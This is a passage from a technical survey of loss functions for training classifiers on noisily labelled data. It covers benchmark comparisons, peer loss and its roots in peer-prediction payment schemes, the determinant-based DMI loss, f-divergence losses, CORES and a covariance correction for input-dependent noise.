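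The first three rows match Wang and colleagues' 2025 figures to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, so they almost certainly come from earlier runs without the new tuning. Wang and colleagues got 61.4% on the worst set and 48.6% on CIFAR-100N with CE. With the joint asymmetric loss they got 81.3% and 59.5%, level with alpha-MAE.

Scores are much higher for methods that do more than change the loss. DivideMix separates out the examples that are probably clean and treats the rest as unlabelled. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it reached 92.6% on the worst set and 71.1% on CIFAR-100N, measured at the best epoch. Replacing its CE with −log(p_y + a) raised these figures to 93.7% and 71.9%, so a robust loss can still help inside a larger method.

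On the first 50 classes of WebVision, SGCE reached 74.0%, against 68.3% for the best earlier loss, 61.2% for CE and 59.4% for GCE. The scores for the other losses again match published ones, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to Ye and colleagues. SGCE was also trained differently, with a constant learning rate until epoch 240 of 250, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement.

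### How the training recipe changes the ranking

Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested the recipe by repeating part of the CIFAR-100 comparison with a learning rate that stayed constant until the last 5% of training, when they divided it by ten.

| Loss | Clean | Uniform 40% | Uniform 60% | Uniform 80% | Class-cond. 20% | Class-cond. 30% | Class-cond. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 75.2 | 50.6 | 35.6 | 21.7 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 49.1 |
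| GCE | 66.6 | 64.1 | 58.4 | 38.5 | 61.0 | 57.6 | 49.0 |
| ANL-CE | 73.1 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 32.9 | 69.9 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| Unhinged | 72.5 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 37.1 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| SGCE | 73.4 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 43.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 | 50.9 |
| Alpha-MAE | 71.6 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 37.2 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 65.0 |

At 60% uniform noise, alpha-MAE drops from first place to fifth of six, although its accuracy rises slightly. At 40% class-conditional noise, it goes from three points below CE to 16 points above. Alpha changed as well as the schedule, falling from 2 to 0.25, which makes alpha-MAE mostly an unhinged loss and explains why the two now score so alike. But the unhinged loss has no alpha, and it gained 22 points with only a new schedule and half the weight decay. A plausible reason is that the cosine schedule keeps the learning rate low for many epochs, which gives the network time to memorise individual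 labels.

Weight decay also affects these comparisons. Earlier ones used the same value for most losses, while Ye and colleagues tuned an extra regularisation parameter for their own. With its own weight decay, CE scored 77.3% on clean CIFAR-100 and 45.5% at 40% class-conditional noise, compared with 70.9% and 41.5% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Some of the published advantage of robust losses over CE therefore comes from poor regularisation of CE.

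For these reasons, scores from different papers can't be combined into one ranking. For GCE on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise, reported scores differ by up to 26 points, more than the gap between GCE and alpha-MAE in the 2026 table. Zhang and Sabuncu reported 82.5% in 2018, with a larger network and the best validation epoch. With the 8-layer network, Wang, Zhou and colleagues got 76.3%, Hu and Ma 68.2%, Wang and colleagues 68.0% and Lemire Paquin and colleagues 56.3%.

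## Peer loss

Peer loss compares the model's loss on the recorded labels with its loss on randomly re-paired inputs and labels. The idea comes from research on how to pay people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Peer loss works with any base loss, including CE, and its guarantee for class-conditional noise does not require a classifier with zero clean risk.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

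Suppose a website pays workers to judge whether images are acceptable. It has no correct answers to check against, so it can only compare workers' reports with one another. Researchers call this problem peer prediction. Paying two workers whenever they agree is a bad solution, because they can agree every time by calling every image acceptable without looking.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway, which they estimate by comparing the two workers' reports on different images. For example, suppose 80% of the images are acceptable and a careful worker judges each image correctly with probability 0.9.

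| Workers | Agreement on the same image | Agreement on different images | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Both always answer "acceptable" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One careful, one always "acceptable" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

Careful workers agree less often than lazy ones, but only careful workers agree more on the same image than on different images.

Dasgupta and Ghosh dealt with questions that have two possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to any number. For each pair of answers i and j, they define

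Delta(i, j) = P(the workers answer i and j on the same task) − P(i) P(j).

The Delta for a pair of answers is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. The correlated-agreement rule counts such a pair as a match. The payment is 1 for a match on the same task, minus 1 for a match on two different tasks.

On average, honest workers earn the sum of the positive entries of Delta. No other strategy can earn more, since each entry counts either once or not at all. A worker who always gives the same answer earns zero on average, because every row and column of Delta sums to zero.

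With two possible answers that are positively correlated between graders, a match means agreement. With more possible answers, matching and agreement can differ. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, a second grader becomes more likely than usual to give it a 2. Under plain agreement, both graders could then earn more by reporting every 2 as a 1. Plain agreement is safe only if seeing one grader's grade makes every other grade less likely from the second grader. Shnayder and colleagues checked 104 questions from online courses in which students grade each other, and this condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

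Correlated agreement fixes this by counting a 1 and a 2 as a match, but it cannot always reward fine distinctions. If "ape" and "monkey" are positively correlated with exactly the same answers, a worker gets the same score whether or not they confuse the two.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the rule as encouraging correlation between answers to the same question and penalising it between answers to different questions. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that the person setting the payments needs to know only which pairs of answers are positively correlated, not the full distribution of answers. This suggests a way to score a classifier against noisy labels without knowing the noise rates.

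### The classifier and the labels as two reporters

Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, treat each input as a task, the classifier as the worker to be scored, and the noisy labels as the other worker's reports. With two classes, they show that if the flip rates e+ and e- sum to less than 1, the best classifier's prediction is positively correlated with the matching label and negatively correlated with the other one. Correlated agreement then reduces to plain agreement, so the score requires only this condition on the flip rates.

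To get a loss, they replace agreement with disagreement and then replace disagreement with any loss L:

peer loss = L(f(x), y) − L(f(x'), y'').

Here x and y are an input and its recorded label, x' is the input of a second example, and y'' is the recorded label of a third. A training step works as follows:

1. Take a training example and compute the loss of the model's prediction on its recorded label.
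2. Draw two other examples at random, and take the input from one and the label from the other.
3. Compute the loss of the model's prediction for that input on that label.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the difference.

A model that always predicts the most common label gains nothing from this, because it does equally well on the re-paired examples.

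### Why the noise rates cancel

Liu and Guo's main lemma says that, on average, noise only rescales peer loss:

noisy peer risk = (1 − e+ − e-) × clean peer risk.

To prove it, write L(+1) and L(−1) for the loss of a given prediction against each label. If the true label is +1, the expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − e+) L(+1) + e+ L(−1) = (1 − e+ − e-) L(+1) + [e- L(+1) + e+ L(−1)].

If the true label is −1, it is

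(1 − e-) L(−1) + e- L(+1) = (1 − e+ − e-) L(−1) + [e- L(+1) + e+ L(−1)].

In both cases, the result is (1 − e+ − e−) times the loss on the true label, plus the same bracketed expression, which depends on the prediction but not on the true label.

The re-paired term splits in the same way, because its label, though taken from another example, is still a true label that noise has flipped at the rates e+ and e-. Its input has the same distribution as the input in the first term, so the expression in square brackets has the same average in both terms. Subtracting the re-paired term cancels that expression and leaves (1 − e+ − e-) times the clean peer risk.

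If e+ + e- is below 1, this factor is positive, and noise does not change the ranking of any set of classifiers. The proof holds even if L is not symmetric and no classifier has zero risk, but it requires the flip rates to depend only on the class. If they also depend on the input, the re-paired label was flipped at the rates for a different input, and the two expressions no longer cancel.

The earlier two-group example shows the benefit of peer loss. In that example, e+ = 0.4, e- = 0.1 and 35% of the recorded labels are positive. The table uses the zero-one loss.

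| Rule | Error on noisy labels | Error on re-paired labels | Noisy peer risk | Clean peer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in A, negative in B | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Negative everywhere | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive everywhere | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative in A, positive in B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

"Negative everywhere" has the lowest error on noisy labels, but the best rule has the lowest peer loss. In every row, the noisy peer risk is half the clean peer risk, because the noise scales it by 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5.

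### What peer loss minimises

Let t be the share of true positives, and let FN and FP be a classifier's error rates on true positives and true negatives. With the zero-one loss, the clean peer risk is minus twice the amount by which the classifier and the true label are both positive more often than chance would produce:

−2 [t (1 − FN) − t × (share predicted positive)].

The share predicted positive is t (1 − FN) + (1 − t) FP. Substituting this and multiplying by the noise factor gives

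noisy peer risk = 2 (1 − e+ − e-) t (1 − t) (FN + FP − 1).

Only FN + FP depends on the classifier, so peer loss minimises the sum of the two class error rates. This sum is twice the balanced error rate, which Menon and colleagues had already shown to be robust to class-conditional noise.

The ordinary error rate is t FN + (1 − t) FP. When t is one half, this is half of FN + FP, so the classifier that minimises noisy peer risk also has the lowest clean error in its set (Liu and Guo, Theorem 2). For other values of t, its clean error exceeds the lowest possible by at most |2t − 1| (Theorem 3). This limit is 0.10 when 55% of examples are truly positive, but 0.80 when 10% are, which guarantees almost nothing.

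The actual loss of accuracy is usually smaller than this limit but can still matter. Suppose that 20% of people are in a group where 30% are truly positive, and the rest are in a group where 5% are, so that 10% are positive overall. Predicting negative for everyone is wrong for 10% of people. The classifier that minimises peer loss instead predicts positive for everyone in the first group and negative for everyone else, which is wrong for 18%.

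Liu and Guo suggest balancing the training data, but the balance that matters is between the true classes, which the recorded labels do not show. In the two-group example, the true classes are already equal in size. Resampling the data until half of the recorded labels are positive would raise the share of examples whose true class is positive to 58%.

Balancing also does not change which rule peer loss selects, because FN and FP do not depend on how common the classes are. It only changes the population on which that rule has the lowest error. In the example with one positive in ten, a classifier trained on balanced data would still be wrong for 18% of people in the original population.

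### Unequal classes bring the noise rates back

To minimise ordinary error when the classes are unequal, Liu and Guo multiply the re-paired term by a weight alpha:

L(f(x), y) − alpha × L(f(x'), y'').

The right weight for the zero-one loss follows from the proof of the lemma. Let u be the share of inputs for which the classifier predicts positive, and h the share of recorded labels that are positive. The average of the expression in square brackets is then e- + (e+ − e-) u, so

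noisy error = (1 − e+ − e-) × clean error + e- + (e+ − e-) u.

The error on re-paired labels is h (1 − u) + (1 − h) u, which equals h + (1 − 2h) u. Subtracting alpha times this removes u if alpha (1 − 2h) = e+ − e-, which gives

alpha = (e- − e+) / (noisy positive share − noisy negative share).

With this weight, the noisy risk is a constant plus (1 − e+ − e-) times the clean error, so it ranks all classifiers in the same order as the clean error does. Liu and Guo's Theorem 4 gives the same weight in a longer form.

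| True positives | e+ | e- | Recorded positives | Exact alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 35% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 46% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 34% | 0.625 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 46% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 58% | −1.25 |

When the true classes are equally common, the weight alpha is 1, which gives ordinary peer loss. When the flip rates are equal, alpha is 0, since the zero-one loss already tolerates such noise. In all other cases, finding alpha requires knowing the difference between the flip rates, which peer loss was supposed to make unnecessary. Liu and Guo acknowledge that finding the exact weight requires some knowledge of the noise rates.

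The last row of the table is outside their definition, which requires alpha to be zero or more. To see why this matters, consider a model that can represent any function. Minimising the weighted loss makes it predict positive wherever the share of positive labels is above

1/2 + alpha × (h − 1/2).

When 80% of examples are truly positive, h is 0.58, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.08 alpha. The formula from Menon and colleagues given earlier puts the correct threshold for these flip rates at 0.4. Any positive alpha moves the threshold further from 0.4, so the best permitted alpha is zero, which removes the peer term. This happens whenever the class with more recorded labels also has the higher flip rate.

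With the same flip rates, if two thirds of the true labels are positive, exactly half of the recorded labels are positive. The threshold is then one half for every alpha, so no weight works. In this case, Liu and Guo suggest discarding some of the examples that have one of the two recorded labels.

The proposed way to choose alpha in practice is to use validation data, whose labels are also noisy. Picking the alpha that gives the highest accuracy on those labels can select the wrong value. In the two-group example, "negative everywhere" agrees with 65% of the noisy labels and the best rule with only 55%, so this criterion would select an alpha that leads to the worse rule.

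Even with the exact weight, noise makes learning from a finite sample harder. Liu and Guo's Theorem 5 limits the excess error to

(1 + alpha)/(1 − e+ − e-) × √(2 log(2/d)/N)

with probability at least 1 − d, where N is the number of examples. The first factor is 2 for balanced clean data and 4 for the two-group example. But the proof applies an inequality for one fixed classifier to the maximum over all classifiers, so the bound is missing a term for the flexibility of the model. Their later bound for smoother losses includes such a term.

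### Peer loss with cross-entropy

In training, L is normally a smooth loss such as CE. Averaging over the random draws shows what peer loss then does. As shown earlier, CE is −s_y plus a logarithm that does not depend on the label. The logarithm therefore has the same average in both terms of peer loss and cancels. The average peer loss is the average of

−s_y + h_1 s_1 + ... + h_k s_k,

where h_i is the share of recorded labels that are i. If all the recorded labels are equally common, this is exactly the multi-class unhinged loss, the symmetric part of CE.

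With ten equally common labels, every example has an average weight of 0.90, whatever the model currently predicts. As with the unhinged loss, examples that the network already classifies correctly continue to influence training and help counteract the wrong labels.

Peer loss also shares a weakness of the unhinged loss: it has no minimum unless something limits the size of the scores. If the model gives a re-paired label a probability of 0.001, subtracting the CE on that label lowers the loss by 6.9 in a single step, and a smaller probability lowers it further.

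Liu and Guo also ask whether minimising peer loss with a smooth L leads to the right predictions, the property called classification calibration. For an input whose true label is +1 with probability a, the average clean peer loss is

(a − t) × [L(+1) − L(−1)].

Noise only multiplies this by 1 − e+ − e−. For two-class cross-entropy with a single score s, the difference L(+1) − L(−1) is −s. Peer loss therefore pushes the score up when a is above t and down when a is below t. If the classes are equally common, this favours the more likely class. But the size of the score doesn't indicate the probability of that class, because no finite score minimises the loss.

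Liu and Guo prove in Theorem 6 that peer loss is calibrated under either of two sets of conditions. One set requires that the classes are equally common, that alpha = 1, and that the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the highest risk when every true label is reversed. Symmetric losses satisfy the last requirement because lowering the loss on one label raises it on the other by the same amount. CE does not satisfy it when the classes overlap, because larger scores would further raise the risk on reversed labels.

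The alternative conditions allow unequal classes. They require alpha below 1, both flip rates below one half, a loss such as the logistic or squared loss whose second derivative is the same for both labels, and

alpha (1 − 2t)(1 − e+ − e-) = (1 − alpha)(e+ − e-).

Solving this equation for alpha gives the exact weight derived above. For unequal classes, the calibration guarantee therefore holds only if the user has found that value.

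Peer loss is not convex in general, because subtracting a convex loss adds a concave term. If the second derivative of L is the same for both labels, however, the average of peer loss over the random draws has a second derivative equal to 1 − alpha times that of L, so the average is convex in the score for any alpha up to 1. Liu and Guo prove convexity only under the narrower conditions they use for calibration. They also cite a result by Natarajan and colleagues that some gradient methods get close to the optimum when the training objective is close to a convex function. In a deep network, the scores are not a linear function of the parameters, so even the averaged objective is not convex in the parameters.

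### More than two classes

Liu and Guo extend the lemma to k classes under the restrictive condition that the probability e_i of mislabelling an example as class i is the same for every true class other than i. The noise factor becomes 1 − (e_1 + ... + e_k), which must be positive. Uniform noise meets the condition and gives the familiar factor 1 − eta k/(k − 1).

Most class-conditional noise does not meet this condition. In the transition matrix for cats, dogs and trucks given earlier, 28% of cats but 1% of trucks have the label "dog". The usual method of adding class-conditional noise to CIFAR-10 does not meet the condition either, because it relabels some trucks as automobiles but does not relabel any birds as automobiles.

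Peer loss can still make the right predictions outside this condition. Suppose there are ten equally common classes that do not overlap, and the only noise is that 40% of cats are labelled "dog". Then 6% of all recorded labels are "cat" and 14% are "dog". For a cat picture, predicting "cat" agrees with the recorded label 60% of the time, 54 points more than the 6% expected by chance. Predicting "dog" agrees 40% of the time, 26 points more than the 14% expected by chance. Peer loss with the zero-one loss selects "cat" until about 56% of cats are mislabelled, slightly beyond the 50% at which "dog" becomes the most common label for cats.

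This happens even though "cat" and "dog" are positively correlated, which is when two workers could profit by merging their answers. A classifier and the recorded labels cannot coordinate as two workers can, because the labels are fixed and only the classifier's predictions can change. But when classes overlap, the expressions in the proof no longer cancel, and peer loss can rank classifiers incorrectly.

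### Experiments

Liu and Guo trained small two-layer networks on ten standard data sets from the UCI repository, using eight random seeds for each result. They flipped the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test labels. They compared peer loss with methods including Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, which used the true flip rates, a symmetric loss, and DMI, an information-based loss covered in the next section.

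The table shows the six data sets in the paper's main results at e+ = 0.4 and e- = 0.2, with the original class sizes and alpha chosen on noisy validation data.

| Data | True positives | Peer loss | Corrected loss, true rates | Symmetric loss | DMI | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 50% | 97.6% | 91.9% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| Splice | 48% | 91.2% | 84.0% | 78.2% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
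| Diabetes | 35% | 73.9% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 67.2% |
| Waveform | 33% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| German | 30% | 67.6% | 68.1% | 53.7% | 57.3% | 53.5% |
| Image | 57% | 67.2% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 86.0% | 59.9% |

Peer loss beats CE on all six data sets, by 5 to 19 points, and on most of them it matches or beats the corrected loss that uses the true flip rates. The German result is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting negative would score about 70%, more than any of the five methods, if the test set has the same class sizes as the full data.

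On Image, peer loss is 19 points behind DMI. A poor choice of alpha may have contributed, since the exact weight there is 1.4, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because CE does not use alpha and also did much worse than with equal class sizes. CE fell from 83.2% to 59.9%, and peer loss from 83.6% to 67.2%.

The main results also cover two other noise settings: e+ = 0.3 with e- = 0.1, and e+ = e- = 0.4. With the original class sizes, peer loss is first or tied for first in 13 of the 18 comparisons. With equal class sizes and alpha fixed at 1, it is also first in 13 of 18, but never on Image. Liu and Guo also tested a support vector machine with a tuned weight for one class, which they call competitive on eight of the ten data sets. This suggests that adjusting the balance between the classes can provide much of the benefit.

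No data set in the table covers the case where alpha should be negative. In the two settings with unequal flip rates, e+ is the larger rate and fewer than half of the recorded labels are positive, so the exact alpha is positive. When both rates are 0.4, an alpha of zero is correct.

The results with equal flip rates suggest that peer loss helps in another way besides correcting for class-conditional noise. A weight of zero would reduce peer loss to the ordinary loss, yet on Splice with the original class sizes, peer loss reached 82.2% and CE only 60.1%. Liu and Guo's accuracy curves on Splice indicate that peer loss reduces overfitting to the wrong labels. This fits the averaging argument, in which correctly classified examples keep their influence throughout training.

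For more than two classes, Liu and Guo report what they call preliminary results on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise:

| Noise rate | CE | DMI | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.67% | 85.11% | 87.72% |
| 40% | 82.09% | 81.67% | 83.81% |

Peer loss leads CE by only 1 to 2 points, and the table includes no measure of variation between runs. The experiment uses uniform noise on equally common classes, where symmetric losses already have a guarantee. It therefore doesn't test the main theoretical advantage of peer loss, its tolerance of class-conditional noise.

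Wei and colleagues tested peer loss on labels containing human annotation errors. On CIFAR-10N, it reached 90.8% accuracy with the majority-vote labels and 82.0% with the worst set, compared with 94.0% on clean labels. On CIFAR-100N, it reached 57.6%, compared with 74.7% on clean labels.

They also trained it on synthetic class-conditional noise with the same transition matrices as the human labels. Accuracy was higher with the synthetic noise than with the human labels, by 1.9 points for the majority vote and 4.7 points for the worst set. These differences are a rough estimate of how much accuracy peer loss loses when labelling mistakes depend on the image as well as the class. On CIFAR-100N, however, accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the human labels, so input-dependent noise does not always make peer loss less accurate.

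## Losses built on the idea of peer loss

Peer loss compares how well predictions match the recorded labels with how well they would match by chance. Other losses make the same comparison differently, either to handle noise to which Liu and Guo's lemma does not apply or to make training more stable. The main experiments on these losses date from 2019 to 2022 and are now mostly of historical interest.

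### The determinant loss

*L_DMI* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure of dependence called determinant-based mutual information (DMI), which also comes from research on peer prediction. DMI is calculated from a k × k table, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of examples with predicted class i and label j. A network's prediction for each example is divided among the rows according to its probabilities. DMI is the absolute value of the table's determinant, and the loss is −log DMI.

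If the predictions are independent of the labels, the rows of the table are proportional to each other and the determinant is zero. A model that always predicts the most common label therefore has an infinite loss.

Under class-conditional noise, an example of true class m has the recorded label j with probability T_mj, whatever the model predicts for it. Adding up over the true classes gives

noisy table = clean table × T,

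where T is the transition matrix. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

noisy loss = clean loss − log |det T|.

The last term is the same for every classifier, so noise does not change their ranking. In the two-group example, with e+ = 0.4 and e- = 0.1, the rule "positive in A, negative in B" gives these tables:

| | True + | True − | Recorded + | Recorded − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
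| Predicted + | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Predicted − | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The clean determinant is 0.30 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the noisy determinant is 0.20 × 0.35 − 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.025. The ratio of noisy to clean is 0.5, which equals det T = 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 and is the same factor as in peer loss.

With two classes, DMI is half the size of the zero-one peer risk, so it has the same weakness when the classes are unequal in size. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the minimiser of DMI, which predicts positive wherever the probability of a positive is above the overall share of positives, rather than above one half. The minimiser outputs only 0 or 1, so its outputs are not probabilities.

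Because DMI uses the absolute value of the determinant, its loss also stays the same if a model swaps the names of the classes. For example, the reversed rule, "negative in A, positive in B", has a determinant of −0.05 and therefore the same loss as the original rule. Xu and colleagues train with CE first, which normally prevents the swap.

DMI's advantage over peer loss appears with more than two classes. Liu and Guo's lemma assumes that every other class has the same chance of being mislabelled as class i. DMI requires only that the transition matrix have a nonzero determinant, so the correct label need not be the most common one. The earlier matrix for cats, dogs and trucks breaks Liu and Guo's condition, but its determinant is 0.58, so DMI covers it.

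Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one-way flips between similar classes. They trained ResNet-34 five times for each setting.

| Share flipped in affected classes | CE | GCE | Forward, estimated matrix | DMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| 40% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| 60% | 64.6% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 89.0% |
| 90% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 58.2% | 85.9% |

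When 90% of trucks are labelled "automobile" but no automobiles are labelled "truck", the labels still contain information that separates the two classes. DMI can use that information, whereas the other losses lead the classifier to predict the majority label.

DMI needs large batches because it is not defined for a single example. Training estimates the whole table from each batch, and a class with no labels in the batch leaves a column of zeros, which makes the determinant zero. Xu and colleagues used batches of 128 or 256. With 100 equally common classes, a batch of 256 is missing about eight classes on average. Even when no class is missing, the average of −log DMI over small batches differs from its value on the full data.

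This is a minor problem with two classes, and DMI is still used in that setting. *From Noisy Historical Maps to Time-Series Oil Palm Mapping Without Annotation* (2026) uses it to train a network to find plantations in satellite images. The labels come from a map with 100-metre resolution, while the images have 10-metre resolution, so each label covers 100 pixels. The resulting label errors probably cluster at the edges of plantations, which would violate the assumption of class-conditional noise.

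### Distance from independence

The two terms of peer loss are averages over two distributions. The first uses the joint distribution of predictions and labels, and the re-paired term uses the product of their marginals, which is what the joint distribution would be if the two were independent. Wei and Liu (2020), in *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise*, train a classifier to push these distributions apart. They measure the distance by an f-divergence,

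the sum over all cells of Q × f(P/Q),

where P is a cell of the joint table, Q is the same cell of the product table, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0.

With f(v) = |v − 1|/2, the result is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells. In the two-group example, the correct rule has a total variation of 0.10 on clean labels and 0.05 on noisy ones, equal to the absolute values of its peer risks. With f(v) = v log v, the result is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals ordinary mutual information.

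To see what noise does, Wei and Liu write each divergence as the best score that any function g of prediction and label can achieve. The score is the average of g over the joint distribution minus the average of a transformed g over the product. For any fixed g,

noisy score = (1 − e+ − e-) × clean score + bias.

The bias comes from the difference between g and its transformed version. For total variation, the transformation leaves g unchanged, so the bias is zero and the same classifier is best with and without noise, for any set of classifiers. If the classes are equally common, that classifier is also the most accurate. For more than two classes, the proof requires either Liu and Guo's condition or labels that flip only within separate pairs of classes.

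Mutual information has no such guarantee, as Xu and colleagues show with a counterexample. In their example, 20% of one class and 40% of the other are mislabelled.

| Measure | Classifier 1, clean | Classifier 2, clean | Classifier 1, noisy | Classifier 2, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0242 | 0.0224 | 0.00321 | 0.00323 |
| DMI | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

Noise reverses the order under mutual information but not under DMI.

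Wei and Liu also prove a weaker result for most other divergences, assuming balanced classes and equal flip rates. This result compares the best classifier only with classifiers that fit the noisy labels at least as closely as the best one fits the clean labels. Over the whole population, no such classifier exists, because equal flip rates bring every classifier's fit closer to chance. It would have to fit the clean labels better than the best classifier does. The result therefore does little to show which other divergences are robust.

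Their experiments on CIFAR-10 included uniform noise and flips within pairs of classes. The figures for the divergences are averages over several runs.

| Noise | CE | DMI | Peer loss | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, about 55% | 71.4% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Pairs, about 20% | 87.2% | 92.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Pairs, about 40% | 61.8% | 27.9% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 46.4% |

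Total variation does best under heavy uniform noise. In the last row it barely beats CE, and DMI does far worse than CE, although the theory covers both. Wei and Liu suspect that heavy label flipping within pairs of classes makes the recorded classes very unequal in size, which causes training to converge early to a poor solution.

### CORES

Peer loss draws its re-paired examples at random, which adds variance to training. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, replace the random draw with its average over the recorded labels. Their method, CORES, minimises

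−log p_y + beta × (h_1 log p_1 + ... + h_k log p_k),

where h_i is the share of recorded labels that are i. At beta = 1 this has the same average as peer loss with CE. A larger beta gives a stronger reward for confidence, since the second term falls without limit as any probability approaches zero. In practice, the program adds 10^(−8) to the probabilities in that term.

The table gives the expected loss for a picture of a cat, assuming ten equally common classes, 40% uniform noise, beta = 2 and no probability below 10^(−8).

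| Prediction | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| "Cat", with full confidence | −25.8 |
| "Truck", with full confidence | −15.6 |
| The label frequencies, 0.6 for "cat" | −4.2 |

Minimising plain CE would lead to the last prediction. CORES ranks even a confident mistake above it.

Confident predictions help the second part of the method, a sieve that drops suspect examples. The sieve keeps an example if the CE on its recorded label is below the average CE over all k labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that it never drops a correctly labelled example if the model gives that label a probability above 1/k, but it can still keep wrongly labelled ones. If a model gives a cat picture 0.6 for "cat", 0.38 for "dog" and 0.0025 for each of eight other classes, the wrong label "dog" has a CE of 0.97. This is far below the average of 4.9, so the sieve would keep the picture with that label. If the model were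 fully confident in "cat", the sieve would keep the picture only if it were labelled "cat".

The main theorem covers input-dependent noise. It says that minimising the CORES loss on noisy labels is equivalent to minimising CE on clean ones, if

1. the classes do not overlap;
2. at every input, the correct label is likelier than any single wrong one;
3. beta lies between two limits.

The lower limit on beta is mainly the largest value of T_ij(x)/h_j, where T_ij(x) is the probability that input x of class i gets the wrong label j. The upper limit is the smallest value of (T_ii(x) − T_ij(x))/(h_i − h_j) over pairs in which i is the more common label. With ten equally common labels, beta has no upper limit, but beta = 2 is enough only if no wrong label has a probability above 0.2 at any input. For the blurred cat, labelled "cat" with probability 0.55 and "dog" with 0.43, beta must be at least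 4.3. If 12% of all labels were "cat" and 8% "dog", beta would have to be at least 5.4 and at most 3, so no value would work. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable beta may not exist for some examples.

Under the first two premises, a model that can represent any function already predicts the right class when it minimises plain CE. CORES also makes the predictions more confident, which makes the sieve work and may keep the network from memorising wrong labels.

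The drawback is that the weight beta needs tuning, since both limits on it depend on the unknown noise rates. Cheng and colleagues suggest a beta of 2 for ten classes and 20 for 100 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained with plain CE for 10 epochs and then raised beta from 0 to 2 over the next 30. On Clothing-1M they kept beta at 0 for 80 epochs and then raised it only to 0.4.

On CIFAR-100 with 60% input-dependent noise, CORES reached 37.9% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for peer loss and 25.3% for CE. Training the network to give the same prediction for a dropped image and an altered copy of it, without using the image's label, raised accuracy to 63.1%, so most of the improvement came from this step rather than from the sieve.

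### Correcting for the covariance

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, work out what input-dependent noise does to peer loss. For two classes and the zero-one loss, let e+(x) and e-(x) be the flip rates at input x, and e+ and e- their averages. Then the noisy peer risk is the sum of

- (1 − e+ − e-) × the clean peer risk;
- the covariance of 1 − e+(x) − e-(x) with the classifier's errors;
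- the covariance of e+(x) − e-(x) with its positive predictions.

"Clean" here refers to the likeliest true label of each input.

Suppose half of the pictures are easy, with both flip rates at 0.1, and half are hard, with both at 0.4. If the two classes are equally common and each classifier's mistakes are split evenly between the classes, the second covariance is zero.

| Classifier | Clean error | Half the clean peer risk | Covariance | Noisy peer risk |
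|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 10% of hard pictures | 5% | −0.225 | −0.015 | −0.240 |
| Wrong on 4% of easy pictures | 2% | −0.240 | +0.006 | −0.234 |

Peer loss selects the worse classifier because its mistakes are on pictures whose labels carry little information. Subtracting the covariance restores the right order.

Computing the covariances requires the true labels, so Zhu and colleagues use proxy labels instead. They train CORES for 65 epochs, keep the labels that pass its sieve and replace the others with the network's predictions. They estimate the covariances by comparing these proxy labels with the recorded ones, then train the network again with the corrected loss. The covariances are averages, which are easier to estimate than a transition matrix for every picture, but the method still depends on an estimate of the noise. On Clothing-1M, they also use the known share of correct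 labels, 61.54%, to set the sieve's threshold.

They prove that for balanced classes the error is at most

4 (1 − t)(d+ + d-)/(1 − e+ − e-),

where t is the share of correct proxy labels and d+ and d- are the average distances of the flip rates from their means. In the example, d+ and d- are both 0.15, so the limit is 0.24 if 90% of the proxy labels are right. The corresponding limit for plain peer loss is 1.2, which guarantees nothing.

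Zhu and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-34 and synthetic input-dependent noise. The table gives the best test accuracy during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
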